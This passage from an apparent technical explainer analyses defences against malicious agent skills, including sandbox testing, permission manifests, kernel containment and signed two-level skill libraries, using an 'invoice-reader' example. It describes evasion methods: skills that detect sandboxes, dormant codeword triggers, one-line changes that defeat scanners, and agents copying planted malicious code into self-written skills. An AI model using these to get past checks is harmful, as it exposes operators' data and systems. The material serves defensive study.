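Only 137 of 2,101 alarms, or about 6.5%, would be real. As with SkillFortify, false alarms outnumber real ones because there are more than 600 harmless skills for every malicious one. At 153 seconds per skill, the scan would take one machine about 174 days and use about 1.4 billion tokens.

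This calculation treats 157 as the true number of malicious skills, although it is only a lower bound. It applies a detection rate measured on ClawHub skills to two other registries, and assumes that attackers use equal numbers of unaltered and altered skills. It also takes the false-positive rate from benchmark skills and assumes that each scan takes the average time.

The share of real alarms is more sensitive to some of these assumptions than to others:

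| Change to the calculation | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| About 80 more malicious skills, which the audit may have missed | 9.5% |
| A false-positive rate of 0.4% | 26% |
| A false-positive rate of 5.7% | 2.4% |
| 12% of skills malicious, as on ClawHub in early February | 86% |
| Only the 4,287 skills that the static check flagged go to the sandbox | 62% |

The two alternative false-positive rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval for three alarms in 150 independent cases. The 150 cases weren't fully independent, so the actual uncertainty is larger. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.14%. To show that a sandbox is that accurate, somebody would have to test it on more than 2,000 harmless skills without a false alarm.

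The last row shows why registries usually run a static check first. Doing so would also cut the scan to less than eight days. But 62% is probably too optimistic, because the harmless skills that a static check flags tend to be the ones that do suspicious-looking things. In Liu and colleagues' sandbox, only 21% of the alarms on flagged skills were real. That sandbox used looser criteria than SkillDetonate, though, because its alarms were only meant to select skills for manual review.

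A registry therefore shouldn't delete skills because of a sandbox alarm alone. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each of the 2,101 alarms, checking them all would take about 525 hours. The manufacturer's task is much easier, because it has only one log to read for "invoice-reader". A log that names the file, the process and the host also gives the reviewer more evidence than a warning about suspicious wording.

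### When the sandbox records nothing bad

In the same calculation, about one in 4,800 of the skills that pass would be malicious, compared with one in 627 before the test. This is a real improvement. In general, passing multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*) = 0.127 / 0.98 ≈ 0.13,

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. But *d* is an average over skills that mostly misbehaved when somebody ran them. For a skill that behaves well in every sandbox, *d* is no higher than *f*, and passing says nothing about whether it is malicious.

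Ji and colleagues examined every malicious wild skill that SkillDetonate missed. In most cases, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to record. In others, the environment lacked something, such as a working server, an access key or an account. A few skills ran past the 15-minute time limit.

Ji and colleagues attribute none of these misses to SkillDetonate's design, which is fair because the detector did detect the bad behaviour that took place. But every miss matters to the importer, whatever the reason. A harmful instruction that the test model ignored is still in the skill when agent A reads it, and A's model might follow it. The test model might also follow it on another day.

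A model that is good at refusing harmful instructions is safer for real work but less useful in a sandbox test, because its refusals hide the behaviour that the test is supposed to reveal. Ji and colleagues suggest training a sandbox agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions. The manufacturer could also test "invoice-reader" twice, once with A's own model and once with a more obedient one.

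*The Devil Wears Markdown* tells its test agent to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped. A skipped instruction counts as evidence of bad intent if it really is in the skill. This works only if the agent recognises the danger.

Some code never runs in a sandbox test because nothing refers to it. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration, but no other file in the skill mentions the script. The test agent had no reason to run it, but a user who came across it might.

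Skills that rely on outside servers are difficult to test in a sandbox. SkillDetonate lets a skill contact outside hosts, which may allow harmful behaviour to unfold but also lets untrusted code reach real systems. Pandey and colleagues blocked open internet access, which is safer for outside systems, but a skill that waits for a server's reply may then do nothing. Simulating the services is a compromise, but it works only if testers know which ones to simulate.

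Other skills misbehave only under certain conditions. Three are especially hard to reproduce:

- A date. A skill could behave well until the end of the quarter. Setting the sandbox's clock forward helps only if the tester happens to choose the right date.
- A user. A skill could act only for a particular company or after a particular request. Liu and colleagues found two skills that stayed dormant until they received a codeword.
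- A real credential. A script that first logs in to the mailbox will stop if the password is fake. The sandbox then records a failed login, and whatever the script would have done in the mailbox remains unknown.

A skill might also detect that it is running in a sandbox. Ordinary malware has done this for years, and Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can simply include a prompt that asks the agent whether its surroundings look like a test. They think no sandbox can be guaranteed to reveal everything a skill might do.

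Repeating the test helps detect behaviour that depends on chance. If a skill misbehaves in a share *q* of runs, the probability that *n* runs all look clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 5%, a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires 59 runs, which take about two and a half hours at SkillDetonate's average speed. But if the skill doesn't misbehave until a date that the sandbox never reaches, *q* is zero there, and more runs won't reveal the behaviour.

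Varying the conditions is better. The manufacturer could use invoices with mismatches, missing amounts and foreign currencies, a few different dates, and a fake mailbox that accepts the fake password. The tester can use the static check to choose which conditions to try, as in SkillSentry. If the script checks the date, for example, the tester knows to change the clock.

Like a static check, a sandbox test needs a third verdict, here for incomplete runs. SkillSentry reports "unresolved" when it can't trigger the behaviour being tested. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which uses sandbox runs to check the findings of a static analysis, labels a run "inconclusive" if the agent refuses, the run times out or the suspicious code never runs. It doesn't count a failure to reproduce bad behaviour as evidence that a skill is harmless. In a system with quarantine, a skill with an unresolved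 or inconclusive result should stay in quarantine until a better test or a person can determine whether it is safe.

Testing the supplier's memory entry in a sandbox is no more help than checking it statically. The test agent would probably pay the new account, and the log would look the same whoever owned the account.

The approval record for "invoice-reader" should include the skill's hash and the conditions of the test: the model, the agent software, the tasks, the simulated services and the dates. If the manufacturer later gives agent A a new model, the hash will still match, but the test will be out of date.

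## Activation and what an approved skill is allowed to do

After "invoice-reader" has passed every check and a reviewer has approved it, the manufacturer still has to decide what agent A may do with it. Activating a skill should mean granting particular capabilities. A capability is a named permission, usually with a target, such as reading one folder or contacting one host.

Most current agents only let the user accept or reject a skill, and an accepted skill can use everything the agent can use, as Unit 42 warns. If the checks miss a bad skill, it can misuse the agent's mailbox, files and payment system. A narrow grant would limit the misuse to what the grant lists.

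Several parties may have a say in that list. Zou and colleagues combine their decisions by intersection:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

A skill gets only the permissions that appear in all three sets: what the developer declares, what the operator grants and what the current situation permits. If the developer's manifest requests access to payments and the operator doesn't grant it, the skill can't make payments. If the operator carelessly grants everything, the skill still gets no more than the manifest requests. A union would instead allow every permission that appeared in any one of the sets.

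Zou and colleagues apply the same rule to skills that work together, which is safe but can be inconvenient. If "invoice-reader" may contact an exchange-rate service and "pdf-text" may not, a workflow that combines them can't contact the service either.

### The grant for "invoice-reader"

In May 2026, Alfredo Metere proposed a detailed scheme for such grants in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*. It includes a vocabulary of nine capabilities, of which "invoice-reader" needs four:

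| What the skill does | Capability |
|---|---|
| Reads the supplier's invoices | `fs.read(invoices/)` |
| Runs its extraction and currency scripts | `spawn.proc`, for these two scripts |
| Fetches exchange rates | `net.egress(rates.example)` |
| Saves the results in a way the system can undo | `fs.write.rev(results/)` |

The other five are irreversible file changes, calls to named tools, posts to outside channels, payments and changes to a database's structure. The manufacturer grants none of them.

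The vocabulary has no capability for reading environment variables, where the currency script finds its access key. Metere calls the vocabulary a minimum that others can extend, and this capability seems a good first addition. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that, under all three, a process could read another process's environment variables if both ran under the same user account. The manufacturer should therefore run the scripts under a separate account and give them only the exchange-rate key.

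A skill's scripts are relatively easy to confine because each runs as its own process. The instructions in SKILL.md are harder to confine because the model reads them and then makes tool calls with A's permissions, which include access to the payment system. Metere applies a skill's rules to the agent's calls while that skill is active, but the skill's text may stay in the model's context long afterwards. It is safer to use "invoice-reader" in a session that can't make payments, and pass only the amounts and account numbers to a session that can.

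### Packaging safeguards in current agents

Most agents have nowhere to record such a grant. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, seven of which concern software packages. They found four of the seven missing:

| Mechanism | In current agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package format | Works differently | A skill's content is itself instructions, so installing it amounts to running it |
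| Registry | Weak | There are many registries and none is authoritative |
| Dependency resolution | Missing | Skills can't state which other skills they need or conflict with |
| Code signing | Missing | Nothing establishes the publisher's identity or revokes a bad package |
| Permission manifest | Missing | Packages don't declare their tools, folders or hosts |
| Version pinning and rollback | Weak | A publisher can replace a good version with a malicious one |
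| Clean uninstall | Missing | Changes to memory and settings remain after removal |

These verdicts come from analyzing documentation and designs, not from experiments. They describe agents in general and have exceptions. NVIDIA signs its skills, for example, and SkillFortify resolves dependencies, but an operator has to add such tools to the agent.

The most important gap in activation is the permission manifest. Li and colleagues want the harness to enforce the manifest, instead of only giving it to the model to read.

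### Metere's manifest and seven loading steps

In Metere's scheme, every manifest has five fields:

- `label`: a secrecy classification, with a rank, the departments or projects concerned, and any limits on sharing.
- `caps`: the capabilities the skill intends to use.
- `signer`: the key that signed it.
- `version`: a number that can only go up.
- `verification`: one of four levels, which express how much evidence there is that the skill stays within its capabilities.

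The runtime, the software that runs the agent, loads each skill at start-up before it reads any outside input. If a step fails, it records the error and doesn't load the skill:

1. It parses the manifest and rejects unknown or missing fields.
2. It looks up the signer in the trust root.
3. It verifies the signature over the manifest and the skill's content.
4. It checks that this signer may sign skills with this classification.
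5. It checks that the operator's own clearance is high enough for the skill.
6. It checks that the signer may vouch for the claimed verification level.
7. It registers the capabilities and the level with the capability gate, which examines the agent's tool calls before they take effect.

Step 6 prevents a supplier with a valid key from labeling its own skill "tested". The manufacturer could accept the supplier's signature as proof of origin but let only its own security team assign a level. The team would then sign a new manifest for "invoice-reader" with the manufacturer's key.

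The skill and its level stay fixed for the rest of the session. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, the gate treats the edit as an irreversible action and logs it whether or not the operator approves. An approved edit produces a new skill, which somebody has to verify before the next session.

### The four levels

- **Unverified** is the default, even for a skill with a valid signature.
- **Declared** means an authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the listed capabilities.
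- **Tested** means the skill has also passed a test with agents prompted to be destructive.
- **Formal** means a tool has produced a proof, which a computer can check, that the skill stays within its capabilities.

The level determines which irreversible actions need a person's approval. An action is reversible if the runtime can undo it on its own, usually by holding a file change in a buffer until it is confirmed. Sending an email and deleting a file from a server that the runtime doesn't control are both irreversible.

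Suppose agent A follows the skill's instructions and makes two tool calls. One requests a rate from rates.example, and the other sends an invoice file to a host that isn't in the manifest. Both count as irreversible here, because nobody can recall data that has left the company. The gate then works like this:

| Level | Request to rates.example | File to the unlisted host |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Needs approval | Needs approval |
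| Declared | The gate approves and logs it | Needs approval |
| Tested | As for "declared", and the runtime checks the session's effects against its log | Needs approval, with the same check |
| Formal | As for "tested" | As for "tested" |

Approval comes from a component that Metere calls the broker. The operator can have it ask a person, apply a file of rules that the model can't reach, consult a remote service or refuse everything. If it asks a person and gets no answer in time, it refuses by default.

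According to the table, the unlisted host could get the file at any level if a tired employee clicked "approve". But *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* also states that the gate denies every capability missing from the manifest, which would prevent this. The manufacturer should choose the stricter rule, because an invoice reader has no reason to contact an unknown host and the attempt can be blocked without asking an employee. If a later version of the skill needs another host, the supplier can add it to the manifest and resubmit the skill for review.

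The table also shows that "declared" already removes every prompt that the higher levels remove, although it rests only on a signer's examination and reputation. So an operator who wants fewer interruptions gains nothing by having the skill tested or proved, even though the evidence would be much better.

### Matching effects to approved actions

For the "tested" level, Metere requires the observed side effects to match the approved and executed actions one to one. Let *D* be the changes observed in a chosen set of objects, such as the files in the results folder, and *S* the logged actions that the gate approved and that succeeded. The check reduces each entry to an operation and a target, and passes if

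*D* = *S*,

counting repetitions. If the log has two writes to march.csv and the folder shows only one, the check fails. The observed objects also have to include outgoing messages, because otherwise an approved upload would leave a log entry with no matching change.

The check detects four kinds of failure: an effect that bypassed the gate, a forged log entry, an approved action that silently failed, and an action that hit the wrong target. Metere also lists failures that it can't detect:

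- The skill writes the wrong content to the right target. If it saves a fraudster's account number in march.csv, the operation and the file are both correct.
- The agent reads data and leaks it through a channel that neither the log nor the observed objects cover.
- Somebody else changes an object between the first snapshot and the agent's first action, so the check attributes the change to the wrong party.
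- An attacker changes the same target as an approved action, and the two look like one.

Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs. It passed every clean run and caught every fault Metere deliberately introduced. But these faults were of the four kinds the check is defined to detect, so the result mainly shows that the software implements the definition correctly.

In the clean runs, the gate approved every irreversible action, including those by agents instructed to clean up or merge files. The runs passed because the log was accurate, whether or not anyone would have wanted the changes. A skill can therefore pass this check while doing damage, as long as its actions go through the gate and are logged accurately. Before activating "invoice-reader", the manufacturer still needs to test in a sandbox whether the skill's effects are appropriate.

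In a second experiment, ten families of language models generated 4,816 attacks and a similar number of harmless requests. The runtime with the check and a scanner for sensitive data blocked 76.3% of the attacks and no harmless requests. Adding a monitor of the agent's behaviour increased the share of attacks blocked to 80.2%, but also blocked 0.6% of harmless requests. Metere reports that the system caught every real attack and that the misses weren't attacks, for example because the model had refused to write one.

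These experiments used enclawed, the open-source reference implementation built by Metere's company, Enclawed, LLC. Independent tests with real skills would be more informative.

### Proofs that a skill stays within its permissions

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997. The producer of a program supplies a proof that it obeys a safety rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The check is mechanical and doesn't require trust in the producer, even if the proof was hard to find.

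Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies this idea to the "formal" level. The proposal has three parts:

1. **Scripts.** An analyser examines each script without running it and computes a set of effects that is certain to include everything the script could do. It works with summaries, such as "some file in the invoice folder", instead of particular values.
2. **Tool calls.** All the model's calls go through one dispatcher that accepts only declared capabilities. A type checker, a tool that checks which values each part of a program can receive, proves that no undeclared call gets through.
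3. **Sequences of calls.** A solver searches for a session of up to *K* calls in which the effects and the log disagree. If it finds none, no such session of that length exists. The one-to-one check covers longer sessions while they run.

For each script, let *E* be the set of effects it can actually have, *Ê* the computed set and *D* the declared set. The analysis guarantees that *E* ⊆ *Ê*, and the runtime checks that *Ê* ⊆ *D*. Therefore *E* ⊆ *D*, and the script can't exceed its permissions on any input.

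The currency script should pass because its only network address is written in the code. If it read the address from the invoice, the analyser couldn't rule out any host, and the script would fail the check. A script that assembles and executes code while running would also fail. The method may reject a harmless script, but it shouldn't accept one that breaks the limits.

Metere demonstrates the method on a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. The manifest declared that the skill would access the network and read from a cache folder, but the analysis found that the script also wrote to the folder. The operator could add the permission or change the script. Catching such mismatches is probably the most common practical benefit, since skill authors often change a script and forget to update its manifest.

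The producer puts the results in a signed bundle. The recipient's runtime repeats the analyses when it loads the skill and uses the producer's results only for comparison.

The software Metere released is weaker than the theory. By default it uses pattern rules, which can miss effects, so the guarantee *E* ⊆ *Ê* doesn't hold. It also replaces the solver with a program that tries every sequence of calls. In the web-page example, each call has four possible types, and the paper covers sessions of up to 100 calls. That makes about 10⁶⁰ sequences, far too many to try.

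The formal definition also has a gap, because it compares kinds of capability, such as network access, but not their targets. Under a literal reading, "invoice-reader" would satisfy the definition even if it sent every invoice to the wrong host, because it has permission to use the network. The web-page example does compare hosts and folders, and an operator should require any proof to do the same.

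Even a perfect version wouldn't prove what a model will do after reading SKILL.md. Metere doesn't try to prove this, and instead treats the model as an adversary that may make any call at any time. The proof limits which calls can take effect, but the model still chooses among them, so no proof about the scripts can show how A will resolve a mismatched invoice.

Metere also calculates a limit on how much information a manipulated model can leak with each call. For *n* declared capabilities, the limit is log₂(*n* + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for the four in the invoice example. But this covers only the choice of capability, not the contents of the call, and a permitted request to rates.example could contain an entire invoice. L3M's quarantined reader doesn't have this problem, because only one of three fixed words gets out.

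### How often to ask a person

Metere's main argument for levels is that people can't carefully approve every irreversible action. If agent A converts the currency of 200 invoices a day, an unverified skill produces 200 almost identical approval prompts. At five seconds each, they take 17 minutes, and an employee who has approved the first 150 is unlikely to study the 151st. The prompt then records that somebody approved the action but provides little protection.

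This is plausible, but Metere doesn't measure it. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence at best, since most of those requests may have deserved approval. A better test would mix a few harmful requests into a normal day's work and count how many of the harmful ones people reject.

Relaxing approval also adds risk. If the security team wrongly marks a malicious "invoice-reader" as "declared", the gate allows every listed action until somebody notices. If each action needed approval, an attentive employee would have a chance to stop it. Better verification and narrower grants reduce this risk.

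A second model could answer some of the prompts. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers built into two coding agents on harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. Claude Code's reviewer used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens per action and Codex CLI's used about 6,000, so reviewing 200 routine requests a day could be expensive.

I would expect most of the conflict to disappear if operators asked people only about actions that need judgement.

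A rule can approve requests to the exchange-rate service and refuse unknown hosts, which frees people to review payments carefully. Metere's gate would automatically approve a declared payment once the skill reached "declared", which seems too early for payments.

### Containment while the skill runs

*Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, by the security company CertiK, argues that security depends too much on review and prompts. CertiK points out that Apple reviews App Store apps but also uses the operating system to isolate each one. CertiK considers OpenClaw's sandboxing and runtime controls too optional and too coarse.

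CertiK's researchers showed that a skill could get past ClawHub's review and run arbitrary commands on the user's computer. According to U.Today, they recommend running third-party skills in a sandbox by default and enforcing separate permissions for each. They suggest keeping agents like OpenClaw away from sensitive data and valuable accounts until platforms do this.

How well permissions work depends heavily on where the system enforces them. A gate that examines only tool calls can detect A starting the currency script, but not what the script does next. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in network access. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal host under all three agents tested. When a real model was in control, Codex CLI reached the internal host this way in all five runs, Gemini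 CLI did so in one, and Claude Code never tried.

AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues, has the operating system enforce the limits:

1. Before a tool runs, a privileged program lists the files and hosts it may access.
2. It installs this list in the operating system's kernel, which handles every request a program makes for a file or a network connection.
3. The same limits apply to any other program that the tool starts.
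4. If a process breaks them, the system pauses it immediately.

The currency script could then contact only the host rates.example, even if every earlier check had missed malicious code in it. The best argument for containment is that this protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis rather than attack tests. The analysis assumes that the kernel works correctly and that the agent has no other route to its tools and data.

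Containment can't prevent harm that the permissions allow. Zou and colleagues say they don't try to stop poor decisions that comply with policy. A malicious "invoice-reader" could send invoices to rates.example if an attacker controlled that service, or save false amounts in the results folder it is supposed to use.

The manufacturer can reduce the first risk by replacing the script's network access with a small service that accepts only a currency code, adds the access key itself and returns a number. The script would then have no access to the key and couldn't attach an invoice to the request.

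False results are harder to prevent, because the skill must be able to write account numbers for A to use. The session that makes payments should therefore compare each number with the supplier's account in the company's own records and hold the payment if they differ.

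## New skills an agent writes after reading an import

Agent A may also write its own skills. Suppose that after processing a few hundred invoices, it saves a skill called "match-invoices", which reuses part of the extraction script from "invoice-reader". The supplier hasn't signed the new skill, no reviewer has examined it, and the limits the manufacturer set for "invoice-reader" don't apply to it. If the supplier's script contains malicious code that every check missed, A may have copied that code. Withdrawing "invoice-reader" would then leave the copy in use.

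### Agents that keep their own skills

*Voyager* (2023) presented an early agent of this kind, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. The agent wrote a program for a task, ran it, corrected it using the game's feedback and error messages, and stored it. It could retrieve stored programs to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world.

Agents now do the same in real work. When Claude Code's `/verify` command has to work out how to build and start a program, it records the steps that worked as a skill in the project. Anthropic says later sessions and other agents follow those steps. In Hermes, the `/learn` command can turn a web page or a folder of documents into a skill, so outside text can become one of the agent's own skills with one command. Nous Research offers a scanner for skills the agent writes, which has its own setting, separate from the approval step.

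OpenClaw has repeatedly changed whether users review new skills before they take effect. In June 2026, OpenClaw's blog post *Skill Workshop* announced that any skill the agent drafted would start as an inactive proposal for the user to inspect. By October the default had changed. A third-party guide, ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, describes a stable release in which the agent edited its own skills without asking, and an October 15 beta that removed proposals altogether. The current manual page, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, again offers drafts as an option, but by default changes take effect immediately. The software saves the previous version first, so the user can undo them.

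Undo works well for a skill that gives bad results, but users have no reason to undo a malicious copy that does its job. OpenClaw refuses to save a skill if its scanner reports a critical problem, although skills the agent wrote bypass the operator's list of permitted skills.

### The EvoMal experiment

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, measured how often an agent copies malicious code from a skill that it has only read. In their study a skill is a single program file, with no SKILL.md. The experiment worked like this:

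1. The researchers built a library of 232 harmless programming tools and added eight malicious ones.
2. They gave the agent 153 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents.
3. For each problem, a search returned the five skills whose descriptions matched it best. The agent saw their source code as reference text and had no way to run them.
4. The agent wrote a new tool for the problem, ran it and stored it as a skill.
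5. The researchers counted the problems for which the new skill reproduced the planted code. Everything ran in a sandbox with fake secrets.

All six language models copied the malicious code into new skills. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 20.3% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 41.8%; Gemma 4, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Devstral Small 2 fell in between. Eight planted skills led to between 31 and 64 new malicious ones, depending on the model. Nearly all of the copies ran during the task and contacted the researchers' stand-in for an attacker's server.

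The search doesn't depend on the language model, and it returned at least one planted skill in 78.4% of tasks for all six models. Their overall rates differ because of how often they copied the code after seeing a planted skill. DeepSeek did so in 53.3% of cases, which gives its overall rate of 41.8% (0.784 × 0.533). With only one planted skill, the rate was still 19.6%.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Wu and colleagues designed the planted skills to encourage copying. With a plain malicious skill, DeepSeek's rate was 11.1%. They also chose tasks that suited the planted tools, and DeepSeek's rate across all 500 benchmark tasks was 25.8%. The agent wrote a new skill for every task, while OpenClaw's agent is supposed to save one only after difficult work that is likely to recur. None of the six language models is among the strongest available now.

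The results extend beyond one agent program. With DeepSeek as the language model, OpenHands and Claude Code had rates similar to those of the simple agent in the main experiment. The ranking of the language models is less stable. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, DeepSeek's rate fell to 24.6% and MiniMax's rose to 30.7%.

### Why checks on the import miss the copy

A blocklist or signature check examines what the attacker submitted, but the copy an agent writes after reading it has a name the agent chose and an author the system already trusts. Wu and colleagues put the names of all the planted skills on a blocklist, and it matched none of 275 copies.

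They also tried a scanner for insecure Python code and two language-model classifiers, one for unsafe content and one for prompt injection:

| Check | Planted skills caught | Harmless library skills flagged | Copies caught | Harmless agent-written skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the malicious code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
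| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The code scanner no longer looks useful once the attacker changes one line. The injection classifier caught every planted skill but also flagged almost half the harmless ones, and it did even worse on the copies.

Wu and colleagues prove that a defence that checks only submitted skills and calls to them by name can't change how often the agent copies a planted skill once that skill is in its context. Such a defence can help only by keeping the skill out of the context. Signatures can do that in a closed library whose trust root excludes the attacker, but not if the supplier itself signed the malicious skill.

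### Removing the original

Wu and colleagues tested whether the malicious code could survive without the attacker by running the agent through further rounds of the same 153 tasks. After each round they replaced half the library with skills the agent had just written. They removed the eight planted skills after the first round.

After five more rounds without the planted skills, three of the six language models were still producing malicious skills at about the original rate or above. Qwen3's rate roughly doubled to 68%, Gemma 4's rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's stayed about the same. GPT-OSS's rate halved, and MiniMax and DeepSeek almost stopped producing malicious skills. Removing the planted skills made no useful difference for Qwen3, whose rate reached 66.7% when they were left in place.

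These results depend on how quickly new skills replace old ones. Few real agents replace half their skills at a time. When Wu and colleagues replaced only a quarter in a test with DeepSeek, while the planted skills were still present, the malicious code didn't spread beyond its initial rate.

A second study, *SkillJack* (2026), also found persistence. It planted harmful material in the records of an agent's past work, from which the software then distilled skills. These skills triggered a policy violation in 10 of 25 tasks, and in 8 of 25 after the researchers had deleted the original records. With so few tasks, these rates are imprecise, but the skills clearly no longer needed their source. The skills were also harder to recognise than the records. In one of the systems tested, a language model judge identified all the harmful records but only 44.4% of the skills made from them.

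### When copies spread

Wu and colleagues describe the process with a formula from the study of epidemics. Call a skill infected if it contains the planted code. The average number of new infected skills that one infected skill produces in the next round is

ρ = *c* × *q* × φ.

Here *c* is the chance that the agent copies the code when it sees the skill, *q* is the number of times per round that the search returns the skill, and φ is the share of newly written skills that enter the next round's library. If the three values stay constant and each new infected skill has one infected parent, *Z*₀ infected skills become on average

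*Z*₀ × ρᵗ

after *t* rounds. The infection tends to grow if ρ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose *c* = 0.6, *q* = 2.5 and φ = 0.9. Then ρ = 0.6 × 2.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and eight infected skills become about 36 after five rounds. If the search returned each infected skill only once per round, ρ would be 0.54, and the expected number after five rounds would be below one. With these values of *c* and φ, the infection grows only if *q* is above 1.85.

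Chance matters when few skills are infected. If the number of new copies per skill follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of independent events, an infection with ρ = 1.35 dies out about 53% of the time when it starts from one skill, but less than 1% of the time when it starts from eight.

Quarantine sets *q* to zero because the search can't return a skill it can't reach. This makes ρ zero whatever the other two values are. Quarantine is attractive because an operator controls the search directly but can only influence how a language model writes code.

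As a forecast, the formula did badly. Wu and colleagues measured its three inputs in the first round and compared the result with the average growth of each language model's copying rate over the next five:

| Language model | *c* | *q* | φ | Calculated ρ | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.145 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.035 |
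| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.871 |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.457 |

The calculated ρ was above 1 for all six language models, which predicted growth, but rates grew for only two of them, so the prediction was wrong for Devstral, GPT-OSS, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The error was most striking for DeepSeek, where the calculation predicted rapid growth and the infection collapsed.

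Some of the gap in size was unavoidable because a rate can't exceed 100%. Qwen3's rate could have grown by at most about 24% per round from where it started. This limit doesn't explain why four rates fell.

The main problem was *q*, which Wu and colleagues measured by adding each infected skill to the original library without competition from other new skills. In the real library, DeepSeek's own skills crowded the search results. Over the five rounds, the search had 765 chances to return one of DeepSeek's infected skills and never did, so the true *q* was zero. The same happened with MiniMax. Both models tended to write narrow tools for one problem, while Qwen3 and Gemma 4 wrote general helpers that matched many later tasks. Wu and colleagues do not say exactly which skills crowded out the infected ones.

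The copying rate doesn't explain the collapse. The other four language models copied their own infected skills at least as often as the planted ones, and three of them did so 1.34 to 1.44 times as often.

An operator therefore shouldn't assume a library is safe because its ρ is below 1. The formula is more useful for showing where a defence can act. It also suggests that general-purpose skills, which are the most worth keeping, are the most dangerous to get wrong.

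### A signed library with two levels

Wu and colleagues propose setting *q* to zero by dividing the library into two levels. A curator, which could be a person or a team, signs every skill in the upper level, and the agent's search returns only these signed skills. Skills that the agent writes go to the lower level, a quarantine.

For "match-invoices", this would work as follows:

1. Agent A writes the skill during a task and may use it for that task.
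2. The software stores it in the lower level, without the curator's signature.
3. When A later searches for help with an invoice, the search checks each candidate's signature over its full record: name, description, content, metadata and date.
4. It also checks that the candidate is in the curator's admission log, which lists each approved skill's identifier and storage location.
5. "Match-invoices" fails both checks, so A doesn't see it.

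If an agent copies an approved skill together with its signature, the signature is still valid on the copy. The search ignores the copy anyway, because the log points to the original's location.

Wu and colleagues prove that this stops the spread under five assumptions:

1. Nobody can forge the curator's signature, and the search always checks both the signature and the log.
2. The agent can't use the curator's private key, add entries to the log or get the curator to sign its skills.
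3. The agent's own skills stay in the lower level for the whole period.
4. A malicious skill may already be in the upper level. The theorem doesn't cover how it got there.
5. The search is the only way for text from the library to reach the language model. Summaries, error messages and old conversations don't repeat it.

Let *s*′ be an infected skill that the agent wrote in an earlier round and *R*(*x*) the set of skills that the search returns for task *x*. Then

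Pr[*s*′ ∈ *R*(*x*)] ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is the security parameter, which determines the key length, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λⁿ for any *n*. In practice the probability is about that of forging the signature. The result holds for any language model and any malicious skill, because the proof doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

If the curator removes the planted skill, copying stops. If the skill stays in the upper level, the agent can keep copying it directly, but the copies don't produce further copies. Wu and colleagues support this with a proof but not with an experiment on the two-level library.

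The second assumption fails if a build service automatically signs whatever the agent adds to a project, so the curator's key has to be separate from any such service.

The fifth is probably the hardest to satisfy, because quarantined text can leak in many ways. OpenClaw's drafts never load as skills, but a user can ask the agent to read every waiting draft and recommend which to keep. This puts all of them into the agent's context before anyone has approved them. Text can also leak through the code that a coding agent writes for a task, because that code is saved in the project. A later session may read it during normal work and copy from it without searching the skill library.

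Even if all five assumptions hold, the first infection can do harm. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that rejected malicious skills when the agent tried to store them. It kept every copy out of the library, but in 49 of the 153 tasks the malicious code had already run, because the agent had tried its new tool before saving it. A two-level library also acts at storage, so it has the same weakness. The manufacturer should therefore run anything A writes under limits at least as strict as those for "invoice-reader", including during the task for which A wrote it.

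### What to promote

The theorem forbids moving any of the agent's skills to the upper level. If a company follows this strictly, its agent never learns from its own work through skills. If the company promotes even one skill, a curator has to decide that it is harmless, with all the difficulties of reviewing an import. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then depends on how often the curator is wrong, and they leave this case out of their analysis.

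Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much catching infected skills would slow the spread. If the curator would otherwise promote every new skill but misses only a share *m* of the infected ones, ρ falls to *m* × ρ. In the example with ρ = 1.35, catching just over a quarter of the infected skills would be enough to stop the growth. The code scanner in the experiment missed 15% of the copies, which would reduce ρ to 0.20. After the one-line change, it missed 93%, which would only reduce ρ to 1.26, so the infection would still grow.

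This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that misses are independent. Copies of the same malicious code resemble one another, so a curator who misses one will probably miss the next.

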